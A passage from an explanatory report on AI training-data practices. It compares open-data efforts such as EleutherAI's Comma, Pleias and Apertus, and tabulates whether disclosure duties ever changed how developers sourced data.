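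EleutherAI said it wanted to show that developers can train useful models without unlicensed text. Its two Comma models, each with seven billion parameters, performed about as well as Meta's first and second Llama models of the same size. That was a respectable result, but those Llama models were about two years old by then.

EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, wrote that lawsuits had not meaningfully changed where companies get their data but had made them much less open about it. Some researchers had told EleutherAI that they couldn't publish their work on data because of lawsuits. EleutherAI is an interested party because it depends on openness, but its account fits what Meta did between its first two Llama papers.

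Pleias, a French start-up, trained its first models only on text that is out of copyright or permissively licensed. In 2024 it presented them as an answer to OpenAI, which had told the British Parliament that nobody could train leading models without copyrighted work. It also advertised them as the first models to comply fully with the AI Act. Pleias is a small company that sells to European governments and businesses, so compliance is part of what it offers them.

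The Swiss universities behind Apertus were less strict. They trained on public web pages, including copyrighted ones, but removed sites that had opted out. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, they also removed older copies of its pages, even those from 2015. They said they had designed the model with Swiss copyright and data-protection law and the AI Act's transparency obligations in mind.

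Respecting opt-outs may do little harm to a model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus, trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but models trained without data from the major publishers did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

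These developers are not typical. EleutherAI is a non-profit and the Swiss universities have public funding, so neither has to outcompete OpenAI to survive. They might have chosen open data even without any law.

### Whether a disclosure duty was ever the cause

| Case | What prompted the response | What changed | Part played by a disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | Outside audit | Data, but few existing models | None |
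| Meta and Books3 | Possibly fear of lawsuits | Wording | None |
| Anthropic's pirated books | Copyright risk, then a lawsuit | How it got books; files to be destroyed | None |
| Cursor and Kimi | A user's discovery | Promised wording | EU duty probably applied but didn't bring out the facts |
| Pangu and Qwen | Anonymous accusation | Nothing announced | None |
| Ten developers in the UK | Regulator | Mostly documents so far | Part of the law the ICO enforces |
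| Meta's exclusion of the EU | Mainly data-protection rules, it seems | Where it offered models | Possibly a small one |
| Apertus | Its developers' own aims | Data | One of several stated reasons |

Apertus comes closest to what supporters of disclosure laws hope for, because its developers cited transparency obligations among their reasons and also changed their training data. They also cited copyright and data protection, and either would better explain why they removed opted-out pages. In the British case, a legal duty to inform people played a part, and so far it has mainly produced more information. No case shows a developer dropping a dataset to avoid having to name it.

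The two cases with the clearest changes to data, LAION-5B and Anthropic, both involved material that was illegal to possess or copy. LAION couldn't have solved its problem by describing its links better, whereas Cursor only needed to disclose its use of Kimi, which was authorised. Most training data falls between these cases, with unclear terms and owners who may never find out it was used, so the abuse images and the seven million pirated books are a poor guide to what a developer would do about an ordinary web forum.

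The cases can't rule out that disclosure laws work, either. Suppose 100 developers hold pirated books, and a new disclosure law leads 20 of them to delete the books quietly. Lawsuits expose five of the others, and four of those pay and delete their copies. Newspapers report the five lawsuits but not the 20 deletions. They could have reported the same five cases if the law had changed nobody's behaviour.
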